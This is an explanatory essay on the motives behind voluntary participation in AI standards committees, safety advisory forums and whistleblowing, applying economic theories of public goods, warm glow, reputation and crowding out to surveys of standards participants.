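# Why people take part in voluntary AI safety forums, standards bodies and whistleblowing channels

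## What are the forums, standards bodies and reporting channels, and what do they ask of people?

Volunteers in AI safety governance help set safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI), or warn that those safeguards have failed, without a legal duty to do so. Some write technical standards in committees. Others advise governments and companies through safety forums or advisory boards. Still others work inside AI companies and report dangers to someone who can act on them.

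Governments rely on such people partly because they lack the knowledge themselves. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) doubt that public agencies will ever know as much about AI as private firms do, citing industry salaries that can reach $800,000 for new PhDs in the field. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of that knowledge.

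### Writing a standard

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a definition of a standard as a document that experts agree by consensus and a recognised body approves, with rules or guidelines for repeated use. Standards bodies organise the writing. The largest in AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint AI committee, SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 national standards bodies took part in the committee's work and another 26 observed. The committee had more than 800 experts, but only about 250 people attended its plenary meetings, half of them online.

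Individuals cannot join SC 42 directly. They usually take part through a national "mirror" committee, which follows the international drafts and decides the country's position on them. The UK's committee belongs to BSI, the national standards body, and has a large workload. In June 2026, BSI's *ART/1* page listed 110 documents in progress and 45 published.

One SC 42 project would create a common data format for reporting AI incidents. According to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation of March 2026, the agency supplies the project's editor. A draft that is to become a full International Standard passes through six stages in ISO's outline of the process:

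1. Proposal. National bodies vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must promise active support and nominate experts.
2. Preparation. A working group writes successive drafts until its experts reach consensus.
3. Committee. Participating members comment and vote on a committee draft, and revisions continue until they agree on the technical content.
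4. Enquiry. All ISO member bodies have three months to consult at home, comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
5. Approval. Member bodies cast a final yes-or-no vote within two months, with the same thresholds.
6. Publication.

If all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote, 33 must be in favour. The three timed ballots alone take eight months, though ISO lets committees skip some steps. These details may have changed, because ISO's outline is undated and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of USNC Current, the magazine of the IEC's American committee, announced a new version of the joint ISO/IEC rules.

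Countries, not individual experts, cast the votes in these ballots, so experts influence a standard mainly by drafting it. Whoever drafts the definition of an "incident" decides, subject to colleagues' objections, which events companies will later count. Companies may ignore the finished standard, but policymakers can make it binding by referring to it in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. Mueller and Yoo add that a firm facing a negligence claim may offer its compliance with a standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it acted reasonably.

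The organising bodies mostly don't pay people for this work. BSI's *Committee member policy* defines membership as an "unpaid, voluntary role". BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* lists three or four meetings a year while a committee has active projects, usually in office hours, with further tasks between meetings. BSI welcomes applications from anyone with an interest in a standard, sets no term limit and lets members leave at any time. Members who join international working groups take on more. BSI's *UK Expert Role Description* (2018) required them to be available for travel at home and abroad, often overnight. Online meetings have since eased that burden.

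In the United States, participants also pay a fee. INCITS, which runs the American mirror committee for AI, charged $2,275 a year for a technical committee in 2024. Under the terms in INCITS's *Membership Info*, one fee covers an organisation's principal representative and any number of alternates. A company that sends ten people would therefore pay $227.50 for each, a tenth of what an organisation with only one expert to send would pay. Ashley Casovan of IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, says from her own experience that participants also need technical expertise, knowledge of the process, diplomacy and patience.

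At these costs, whether people can take part depends heavily on their employer. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, says that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to engage. Large multinationals maintain teams of experienced standards experts, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that industry supplies most members of the European AI committee, even though the committee is formally open.

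Standards bodies make some provision for everyone else. According to an undated notice from RoSPA, a British safety charity, BSI's consumer representatives are offered travel and subsistence but no pay for their time. ANEC, which speaks for consumers in European standardisation, may place a representative on any committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (ANEC, *Ongoing and past projects*). SC 42 also gives outside organisations in "liaison" access to its documents. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, among these organisations. This kind of access lets them influence the text but not vote on it.

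The officers of the American mirror committee in 2024 came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller firm, CertientAI, according to INCITS's *AI* page. No law obliged these companies or their staff to take part, which is all that "voluntary participation" means, so an engineer may still have little choice if a manager assigns the work. People in this position are sponsored participants, meaning that an employer with a stake in the result pays for their time and travel. The company decides to pay, the participant decides to accept the task and put effort into it, and their reasons can differ. The participant's obligations can also conflict, because BSI expects a member to take briefs from any nominating organisation and report back to it, while ISO expects members of a working group to act as independent experts.

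### Advising a government or a company

Safety forums bring organisations together to share practices and comment on policy. On advisory boards, individuals advise one host, such as a company or a ministry. Both forums andboards have looser rules than standards committees, and the host usually writes those rules.

One such forum is NIST's AI consortium, which NIST founded alongside the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 presidential order. Its members are organisations, which pay their employees for the time they spend on the consortium's work. NIST discussed its 2024 plan for AI standards with the consortium before revising the draft. In 2026 NIST still counted the consortium among its sources of input for "zero drafts", texts that it prepares with public comment and then submits to standards bodies.

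Members of such a forum can argue, supply evidence and learn the host's plans early, but they cannot make the host do anything. The same is true of advisory board members, who lack the votes and legal duties of company directors. Hosts of advisory boards choose whom to invite, and some pay a fee or expenses. The time required depends on how much advice the host wants. Members also take a less obvious career risk, because they lend their names to a host whose later decisions they do not control, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from explaining that they disagreed. Membership is more voluntary for an individual adviser, who can resign, than for an employee sent to a forum by a company, whose position is like that of a sponsored participant on a committee.

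People can also give advice without joining anything. NIST accepts comments by email and gathers views at listening sessions. Although commenting takes little effort, the agency received only 57 comments on the public draft of its 2024 plan for AI standards.

### Reporting a danger from inside

Whistleblowing means that a current or former insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Internal channels, such as a manager, a compliance office or a hotline, keep the report within the company, and some frontier AI companies publish policies for such reports. External channels take it to a regulator, legislator, journalist or support organisation. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, about employment agreements that they believed illegally restricted staff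 from warning the authorities.

An engineer becomes a possible whistleblower by chance, after coming across a skipped test or a concealed failure at work. The employer does not usually pay for the time spent reporting, since it is often the subject of the complaint. The reporter may need a lawyer and may face retaliation, such as dismissal, harassment, lost pay or exclusion from later jobs. If the company offers a departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise it, the employee may also have to choose between money and the freedom to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, put his equity at risk by refusing to sign one when he left OpenAI in 2024.

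The burden of committee work is fairly predictable, shared by many people and often borne by employers. Reporting a concern places an uncertain and potentially very heavy burden mainly on one person. A report can reveal facts that no committee would see, but its effect depends on whether the recipient believes it and has authority to act.

Reporting is voluntary when the law leaves the choice to the employee. This excludes reports made under a legal duty, such as the duty some professions and contracts impose to report certain hazards. Employees who feel morally unable to stay silent are still reporting voluntarily.

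### Four families of motive

The reasons someone might join a committee or board, or go to a regulator, fall into four groups. Separating them is useful in practice because each leads us to expect a different response when circumstances change.

| Family | What moves the person | A change that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Material gain or protection from loss, such as pay, contacts, early knowledge of rules, or a reward for reporting | The payment or advantage disappears |
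| Reputation | The wish to appear a good or able person to others or to oneself (the image motive) | Nobody learns who contributed, or the role loses its prestige |
| Professional norms | A belief that a competent member of the occupation does this, and that colleagues expect it | Respected colleagues stop doing it |
| Civic commitment | Concern for people outside the company or profession, or a sense of duty towards them | The person concludes that taking part will not help anyone |

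These motives overlap. A good reputation can lead to a better job, so seeking one may be a form of long-term self-interest. Professional codes commonly ask members to protect the public, which brings professional norms close to civic commitment. One person can also have all four motives. The editor of an incident-reporting standard, for example, may enjoy the standing, want the contacts, regard careful documentation as ordinary engineering and hope to prevent accidents. In such a case, asking which motive's loss would make the editor stop is probably more useful than asking which motive is the "real" one.

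The last row of the table also depends on expected efficacy, a person's belief that taking part or reporting will change something. Someone who cares a great deal about the public may still do neither because the committee seems controlled by special interests or the regulator seems inactive.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation. Exit is leaving it, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice is trying to change it by speaking up.

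Exit is often simpler than voice, but the organisation learns little from it about what went wrong. Voice provides more information, but it takes more effort and works only if someone listens. A credible threat to leave can give a complaint more force. But if leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses their criticism. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps some of these members in the organisation long enough to try voice.

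Standards experts use voice when they object to a draft and exit when they stop attending. An adviser who resigns with a public letter uses both, as does an employee who leaves an AI company and then talks to a journalist, though a non-disparagement agreement may make silence a condition of leaving on good terms. Many people stay and say nothing, which leaves almost no trace for researchers to find.

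### What counts as evidence

People tend to give flattering reasons for what they do. A committee member who joined to see the rules early may tell an interviewer that the reason was public safety, and may sincerely believe it. Participants sponsored by an employer can also mix the employer's purpose with their own in their answers.

Researchers also know far less about people who never took part. Standards bodies keep lists of members but not of experts who considered joining and decided against it, and employees who saw a danger and said nothing have good reason to stay hidden. This gap can badly mislead researchers about why people join. Suppose 50 of 1,000 qualified experts join a committee, and 40 of the 50 say they care about public safety. If 760 of the 950 who stayed away care just as much, then 5 percent of the concerned experts joined (40 of 800), and so did 5 percent of the unconcerned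 (10 of 200). The concern, though genuine, would then not explain who joins, even if a survey of members alone suggested that it did.

It helps to sort evidence into three grades. The weakest is stated motives, the reasons people give for what they did. These can reveal considerations an outsider would have missed, but they are poor evidence of which consideration was decisive.

Intentions stated in surveys rank somewhat higher. Researchers describe a situation and ask respondents what they would do. They can also vary one detail at random, such as by offering half the respondents an anonymous channel, and compare the answers. However, respondents don't risk their salary by promising to report a dangerous model.

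Observed behaviour is the strongest grade of evidence, because the people who joined, resigned or reported faced the actual consequences. But attendance records don't show whether a member came for the contacts or out of conscience. Behaviour reveals more about motive when one incentive changes and the others stay the same, for example when a standards body starts paying travel costs for some academics but not for comparable ones. Whistleblowing can rarely be tested this way, because it would be unethical to expose employees to real danger and retaliation to see who speaks up. Much of the experimental research on reporting therefore measures intentions or uses small stakes in a laboratory.

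## Why contribute when everyone shares the benefit?

A common format for AI incident reports would help every company that uses it and everyone it makes safer. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because people enjoy it whether or not they helped produce it. An engineer who prevents an accident by reporting a skipped test also provides a public good. In both cases a few people bear the burden and many others benefit, so it is not obvious why anyone volunteers.

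### The free-rider argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists had long assumed that they would. A member of a large group bears the full burden of contributing but receives only a small share of the benefit, and can get much the same share as a "free rider" by leaving the work to others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

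Suppose that one expert's work on a standard would save an industry $10 million and cost $60,000. If 500 companies of equal size share the saving, each gains only $20,000, so none will send the expert, even though the industry would recover the cost more than 160 times. But a company with a tenth of the market would gain $1 million and would pay even if nobody else did. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged". Several middle-sized companies can sometimes fill the same role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, though, that they cannot punish free riders by stopping work without also harming themselves.

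Olson argued that in small groups, the small members tend to exploit the large ones, who bear more than their share of the cost. This seems only partly true of technical standards, because a large company that pays for the drafting also influences the draft and may consider the money well spent.

Most large groups have no member with so much at stake. Olson argued that they act only when each member also has a "selective incentive" to help, meaning a benefit only contributors receive or a penalty for everyone else. A committee seat brings several such benefits, including contacts and an early view of the rules. Friendship and prestige count too, because a group can withhold them from people who do not help. Olson thought these social incentives worked mainly where people meet face to face, and worked in large groups only if those were federations of small ones. The standards system is roughly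 such a federation, since international committees draw their experts from national mirror committees whose members can get to know one another.

An employee who discovers a danger also belongs to a small face-to-face group, but social pressure in that group may discourage them from reporting it. Colleagues often share an interest in launching a product on time, and they can shun the person who delays it.

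Even people who have joined a committee have reason to leave the work to others. Olson treated a meeting's decisions as a public good for those who attend. As the meeting grows, each member's preparation makes less difference to the result, so each has less reason to study the papers. He cited John James's finding that subgroups that took action at a large bank averaged 6.5 members, while other subgroups averaged 14. This is weak evidence because the bank seems to have chosen small committees for jobs that called for action.

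Olson reasoned that even an unselfish person would see no point in a contribution too small for anyone to notice. This argument is more convincing for joining a committee than for reporting a danger. A committee of 50 will probably produce much the same text if one more person joins, but one engineer may be the only person who both knows about a concealed failure and is willing to reveal it. An engineer in that position who cares about the public has a strong reason to act. If several colleagues saw the same failure, though, each can wait for another to report it.

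Olson accepted that conscience can work as a selective incentive, because only those who fail to help feel guilty. But he kept moral motives out of his explanations, partly because nobody can prove what motivated a particular person.

### The satisfaction of contributing

Other researchers gave such motives more weight. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that donors may respond to social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a "warm glow", the private satisfaction of having given. In his model, a person's wellbeing can depend on private consumption, the total supply of the public good, and the person's own gift. A pure altruist cares only about the first two, and so doesn't mind whose money pays for the good, while an impure altruist also cares about their own gift.

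Pure altruists and people who also enjoy giving react differently when others give more. Suppose a woman gives $50 a year to a charity, and the government then taxes her an extra $20 and passes it to the same charity. If she is a pure altruist, she cuts her gift to $30, because the charity ends up with the same amount. If she also enjoys giving, she cuts it by less than $20.

As Andreoni recalled in later work, pure altruism implies that the fraction of people who contribute will shrink to zero in large populations, where each person can rely on many others. That is hard to reconcile with organisations such as the American Red Cross. Warm glow helps to explain why so many people still give, but its strength is harder to establish. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, pointed out that the usual experiment measures only once how far donors cut back when others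 give. Under impure altruism, the size of that cut depends on how much others already give, so a single measurement cannot show how strong the warm glow is.

Warm glow can help safety work by keeping people on a committee even when others would do the job without them. But it can also keep them on a committee that achieves nothing, whereas a pure altruist would leave and spend the time elsewhere.

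Researchers who study government employees developed a related idea, public service motivation. James Perry and Lois Wise, in *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990), defined it as a predisposition to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions. These motives can be "rational", such as the wish to take part in making policy, norm-based, such as a sense of duty to the public interest, or affective, such as compassion. Perry and Wise expected people with more of this motivation to seek out public organisations, perform better there and need fewer material rewards. An expert with "rational" motives may sit on a committee simply because they enjoy shaping rules, without being especially generous.

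Much of the later research on public service motivation uses questionnaires, and the motives people state may not be their actual ones. It is also hard to tell whether officials with high scores chose the job because of their attitudes or acquired those attitudes at work.

The psychologists Gil Clary and Mark Snyder asked instead what volunteering does for the volunteer. With colleagues, in *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers* (1998), they presented a questionnaire that covers six functions:

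- **Values:** acting on concern for others.
- **Understanding:** learning something, or using skills that would otherwise lie idle.
- **Social:** spending time with friends, or doing what people close to the volunteer think important.
- **Career:** gaining experience or contacts that help at work.
- **Protective:** easing guilt or escaping from personal troubles.
- **Enhancement:** growing as a person and feeling better about oneself.

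Two people can do the same work for different reasons, as open-source programmers do. Clary and Snyder expected volunteers to be more satisfied when the work gave them what they came for. A young researcher who joins a standards committee to learn may lose interest if senior members do all the drafting, even if the standard turns out well. The six functions suit regular, planned work like this better than whistleblowing. For an engineer who expects to lose friends and a job by reporting, values are the most likely of the six to matter, perhaps along with relief from guilt.

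### Reputation and payment in one model

These accounts don't explain why a payment might put volunteers off. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) argue that people want to seem public-spirited and not greedy, but observers can't see their motives. If volunteers are paid, observers may think they acted for the money.

In the model, each person chooses how much to take part so as to make this sum as large as possible:

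(v_a + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + μ_a · E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y · E(v_y | a, y)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is the amount the person does. For a yes-or-no decision it is 1 or 0.
- v_a is the intrinsic value that the person places on each unit of participation, whether out of concern for the result or pleasure in helping.
- y is the payment per unit. A negative y is a charge for taking part.
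- v_y is the weight that the person gives to money.
- C(a) is the cost in time and effort.
- E(v_a | a, y) is the observers' estimate of the person's public spirit, given the act and the payment. E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of the person's love of money.
- μ_a is how much the person gains from appearing public-spirited, and μ_y how much the person loses by appearing greedy. Each combines the visibility of the act, x, with an underlying concern for image, γ, so that μ_a = x · γ_a and μ_y = x · γ_y.

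The "observer" can also be the person's own later self. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people remember what they did more easily than why they did it, so a payment can damage someone's self-image even if nobody else hears of it.

A payment therefore makes taking part more attractive, especially to people with a high v_y. When they join, taking part can become a poorer sign of public spirit, and some people who came partly for the reputation may leave. Total participation rises only if more people join than leave.

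### A worked example

Suppose that 100 experts could join a committee. Eighteen are strongly civic and value taking part for its own sake at 12, while 2 are weakly civic and value it at 2.5. Another 30 are money-minded and 50 are neither, and both groups value it at 0. The burden of taking part is 12 for everyone. To keep the sums simple, we assume that nobody minds appearing greedy (μ_y = 0). A person's reputation is worth 10 times the probability that observers assign to that person being civic.

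Without payment, the 20 civic experts join and the other 80 stay out. Observers who know this can be sure that every member is civic, so joining brings a reputation worth 10 × 1 = 10, compared with 0 for staying out.

Now the committee pays each member 5. The 30 money-minded people count money double (v_y = 2), so the payment is worth 10 to them and they join. With the 18 strongly civic people, the committee has 48 members, of whom 18 ÷ 48 = 37.5 percent are civic. A member's reputation therefore falls to 10 × 0.375 = 3.75. Of the 52 people outside, 2 are weakly civic experts, so staying out earns a reputation of 10 × 2 ÷ 52, or about 0.38.

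| Group | People | Joining unpaid | Joining for a payment of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly civic | 18 | 12 + 10 − 12 = 10: joins | 12 + 5 + 3.75 − 12 = 8.75: joins |
| Weakly civic | 2 | 2.5 + 10 − 12 = 0.5: joins | 2.5 + 5 + 3.75 − 12 = −0.75: leaves |
| Money-minded | 30 | 0 + 10 − 12 = −2: stays out | 0 + 10 + 3.75 − 12 = 1.75: joins |
| Neither | 50 | 0 + 10 − 12 = −2: stays out | 0 + 5 + 3.75 − 12 = −3.25: stays out |

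Membership has more than doubled, from 20 to 48, but the committee has lost 2 civic members, and the civic share has fallen from 100 to 37.5 percent. An organiser who looked only at total membership would miss this loss. The committee spends 240 on payments, and 90 of that goes to people who would have joined unpaid. A payment of 7 would bring the weakly civic back, since they would gain 2.5 + 7 + 4 − 12 = 1.5. The committee would then have 50 members, 40 percent of them civic.

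The number of participants can thus rise while the mix of people changes, and which matters more depends on the work. If a draft needs careful checking, 28 extra people may be welcome whatever their reasons for joining. But the organiser should worry about having selected people who respond strongly to money if members must sometimes resist companies that could later employ them.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, payment poses the greatest danger to participants' reputations around the point where an activity stops costing them money and starts to earn them a profit. For professionals, that point depends on the value of the time they give up. Refunding a train fare should therefore do little harm, while a fee well above normal earnings might do a lot.

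Public praise can raise similar suspicions, because observers may conclude that a volunteer wants attention. In one version of the model, the average reputational reward for very visible acts grows with the cube root of visibility, so making such an act eight times as visible would only double the reward.

### How often does payment backfire?

Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that a payment adds to existing altruism, according to *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997). That assumption would be wrong if crowding out occurs, meaning that a payment or penalty reduces moral or civic motivation.

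In the early 1990s, before a Swiss referendum on where to store nuclear waste, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee went door to door asking residents whether they would accept a repository in their own community. About half said yes, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013), although people generally thought the site was potentially dangerous and would lower the value of their property. When the interviewers asked again, this time offering each resident an annual payment of between about $2,200 and $6,500, only about a quarter agreed. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, also reports a strong fall in support.

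Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996) attribute the fall to a refusal to take bribes and a loss of public spirit. But people were answering an interviewer, not voting, and the same people answered both questions, so some may have wanted to show that they could not be bought. The offer may also have made the repository seem more dangerous. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) describes a large randomised experiment in Germany with the same ambiguity. Payments to the community made no difference to acceptance of new power lines, and payments to individuals reduced it, either because they displaced a willingness to help or because they alerted residents to possible harm.

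In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents came late. They counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who were ten minutes or more late had to pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. While the fine was in force, average weekly late arrivals per centre rose from 8.0 to 16.4 at those six centres and fell from 10.0 to 9.2 at the other four, which had no fine. The researchers ended the fine after 12 weeks, but the six centres still averaged 18.7 late arrivals a week in the study's final four weeks.

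Many people think the fine crowded out guilt, so that parents now felt they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on parents feeling less guilty. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still knew this after the fine ended. A damaged social norm could also explain why the change lasted. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) shows in a theoretical model that withdrawing a payment need not restore the norm it displaced. The day-care data do not show which explanation is right.

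Later survey experiments did not reproduce the pattern and showed very little sign of crowding out. Online respondents who imagined themselves in the parents' position expected to be late less often under a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once it ended. These are stated intentions, so they do not overturn the evidence of what parents in Haifa did, but ten centres in one city are a narrow basis for a general rule.

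Blood donation is a closer parallel to the worked example. Bénabou and Tirole cite William Upton's finding that a payment brought in new donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free. They also describe an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a donor programme. An offer of about $7 cut the share of women who joined from 52 to 30 percent. The share of men who joined rose from 28 to 37 percent, which could easily be chance. When people could pass the money to a charity, 53 percent of the women joined. The model explains these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, but the experiment did not show that they do, and the groups were small.

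Other results also suggest that crowding out occurs, but they don't establish how common it is. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated an experiment from Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017). But Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge ample evidence that incentives work as economists expect, for instance in ordinary jobs. Crowding out therefore seems to be a real risk in some settings, particularly where a modest payment changes what an act appears to mean, but not something to expect whenever people are paid.

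Some separate evidence supports the image motive. When Switzerland introduced postal voting, citizens could vote with less effort, but their neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Patricia Funk, whose work Bénabou and Tirole cite, found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes.

### Predictions for a committee seat and a report of danger

The theories lead to different expectations about who will act:

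| Theory | Committee seat | Report of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding and selective incentives | Companies with a large stake send people. Others come for contacts or early information. | Few people report without a reward or a penalty for silence. Each witness waits for another. |
| Warm glow | Members stay even if others would do the work. | An employee may report even after a colleague has done so. |
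| Public service motivation | People who value public duty or enjoy making policy join, and need less pay. | Employees with a strong sense of public duty report more than others who saw the same danger. |
| Functions of volunteering | Members stay if the work gives them what they came for. | Values and relief from guilt matter most. |
| Reputation and payment | Prestige attracts members. Generous pay changes who joins. | Praise encourages reports. A large reward makes the reporter look greedy. |

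Bénabou and Tirole's model also suggests why staying silent may do little harm to an employee's reputation. Observers can infer little from a failure to act if they cannot tell who had the chance, and few outsiders know which engineers saw a test result. An expert who avoids committee work has a similar excuse, since the employer may have refused to pay for the time. In both cases, the hope of honour probably motivates people more than the fear of shame.

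The free-rider argument and the reputation model differ most on the effects of rewards for reporting, which researchers have also tested in experiments. On the free-rider view, a larger reward should bring more reports. In the reputation model, it may also deter some conscientious employees and make observers doubt the motives of those who come forward. That risk should be smaller when the reward only replaces lost income, because the reporter makes no profit.

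## What brings experts into AI standards committees?

Employers pay for most members of standards committees to take part. An employer may want to shape a regulation, while the engineer it sends may mainly enjoy solving hard problems. Evidence of one's motives is therefore weak evidence of the other's.

### Why employers send people

*Motives to standardize* (Blind and Mangelsdorf, 2016) analyses a 2008 survey of German firms that make machinery or electrical equipment. The survey drew 375 replies, a response rate of about 9 percent, and 62 percent of the firms that replied had more than 250 employees. The ranking of motives is based on 268 firms active in standardisation, which rated 12 motives from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high importance). Blind and Mangelsdorf then sorted the motives into five groups using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together.

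| Group | Motives in the group | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Making regulations friendly to industry; preventing or anticipating regulation | 0.91 |
| Company interests | Getting the firm's own content into a standard; preventing standards that conflict with its interests | 0.81 |
| Knowledge | Getting a head start; learning from unrecorded discussions; keeping track of other firms' technology | 0.55 |
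| Market access | Opening new markets; reducing trade barriers; making products compatible with those of other producers | 0.53 |
| Technical problems | Solving problems of the industry or of the firm | 0.35 |

Industry-friendly regulation was the highest-rated single motive, at 1.18, followed by enforcing the firm's own content, at 0.82. Solving the firm's own technical problems came last, at −0.06. The knowledge motives are selective incentives in Olson's sense, because a firm that stays away can use the finished standard but misses the discussion. Blind and Mangelsdorf found that these motives mattered especially to small firms, which can learn from research they could not afford to do.

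Blind and Mangelsdorf interpret the wish for "industry-friendly" standards as a wish for standards that firms can implement efficiently, which a strict but clear standard might satisfy. The questionnaire had no item on public safety, so the survey cannot show how much firms cared about it. Two industry associations helped design the questions, and the firms that replied may have been unusually interested in standards.

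Firms' behaviour partly supports what they said about knowledge. Bar and Leiponen (2014) followed companies in a wireless telecommunications standards body, where small committees develop new specifications. A company's existing connections influenced which committees it supported. Companies were also more likely to support a committee when their own technology was very different from that of the firm that started it. This is more consistent with hoping to learn or find new partners than with only wanting to promote their own technology.

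Companies can earn large royalties when a wireless standard incorporates their patents. Handset makers have paid the American company Qualcomm billions of dollars since a 1993 standard incorporated its patents. AI safety standards mostly don't offer this kind of income. They deal with matters such as risk management and bias, and AI products can usually function without them. Influence over regulation, the German firms' chief motive, is therefore probably even more important in AI, at least where a standard helps companies comply with a law.

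### What the experts gain

Engineers give different reasons from their employers. *Motives to publish, to patent and to standardize* (2022) reports a survey of engineers at two German carmakers. They rated the satisfaction of the work above reputation and career, and money played no part in their contributions to standards. *Publishing, patenting, and standardization* (2018) reports a survey of 129 researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. Commercial motives drove their patenting, but intrinsic motivation was the main influence on their standards work. The second survey is somewhat better evidence because it also related the researchers' motives to how much they published, patented and worked on standards.

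The carmakers' engineers already had salaries, so their answers suggest only that they weren't looking for extra money, not that experts would do the work for nothing. Enjoying a puzzle is also different from civic commitment, and the enjoyment may fade once the remaining work is tedious.

Committee work can also build social capital, meaning the resources a person can draw on through relationships. *Social Capital for Hire* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) studied engineers on a US wireless standards committee who changed employers. Companies that hired well-connected engineers gained influence over standards because they also gained the engineers' relationships. A delegate who knows the other members can predict who will support a proposal and make informal deals that people trust. Companies gained less influence from these hires when their existing staff already had ties to the same firms.

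The study shows that contacts made on a committee are valuable to a later employer, but not that anyone joined to make them or that the engineers earned higher salaries as a result. Relationships also seem to matter at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical rules. Records of who wrote standards together there between 2010 and 2019 show that participants who linked otherwise separate groups had more success getting standards published, though having more collaborators helped only up to a point.

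Isaak (2005), in *The Role of Individuals and Social Capital in POSIX Standardization*, drew on more than 15 years of work on POSIX, a set of standards for Unix operating systems. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which ran the project, treated participants as individuals rather than as representatives of firms. Isaak concluded that their goals and influence were not just those of their employers and could follow them from one job to the next. This is an insider's account of one project, but a survey at a single moment would miss this persistence across jobs. An engineer who argues for the same position under successive employers probably holds it personally.

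POSIX also shows how much volunteers depend on their employers. In *Happy Birthday, POSIX!* (1998), Stoughton described the convener's post in the international working group as influential but voluntary, and said it required an employer's full support. Nobody had volunteered to take it over in a year. USENIX's *End of an Era* reports that Canada's POSIX group once drew 20 to 30 people to each quarterly meeting but eventually shrank to four who occasionally exchanged emails. It attributes this partly to a decline in the technology sector. A mature standard may also need fewer people, but the downturn should have mattered less if the satisfaction of the work had been enough to keep members.

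### Working for the company and the committee

A sponsored participant can usually serve both the employer and the committee. A clear test procedure, for example, may be good engineering and also save the company money. Serving both is harder when a requirement would make a product safer but be expensive for the employer. One delegate told Dokko and Rosenkopf that negotiators commonly said in private "this is not what I believe" and explained that their company required them to take that position. This lets them follow instructions without losing the trust of colleagues they may meet again when working for another employer.

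Such conflicts matter more when a standard supports a law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards for the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission accepts one of these "harmonised" standards, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory uses public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation to describe how corporate members influence the committee.

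Some of this influence comes before anyone votes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it will be for the company to comply. The draft can therefore serve the employer's interest even if the engineer who submits it sincerely thinks it is the best text available.

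Experts who represent different countries may work for the same company, and their comments on a draft can reveal this. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts defend comments by colleagues from the same company who represented another country. Colleagues may agree because they have worked on the same problems, but their agreement is poor evidence of a consensus among the countries they represent.

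Formal votes are the least informative about individuals, because countries cast them. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, but the rules required them to present the position their national committee had agreed. They still had some discretion. One member said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." Minutes that recorded only the abstention would not show this influence.

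### Who takes part in AI standards

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about international standards, using fairness in large language models as a case study. They sought a wide range of people, including members of traditional standards bodies, people from rival organisations such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and industry. They did not say how many came from each group. An ISO research grant supported the work, but the report does little to promote ISO and discusses the interest that standards writers have in promoting their own institutions.

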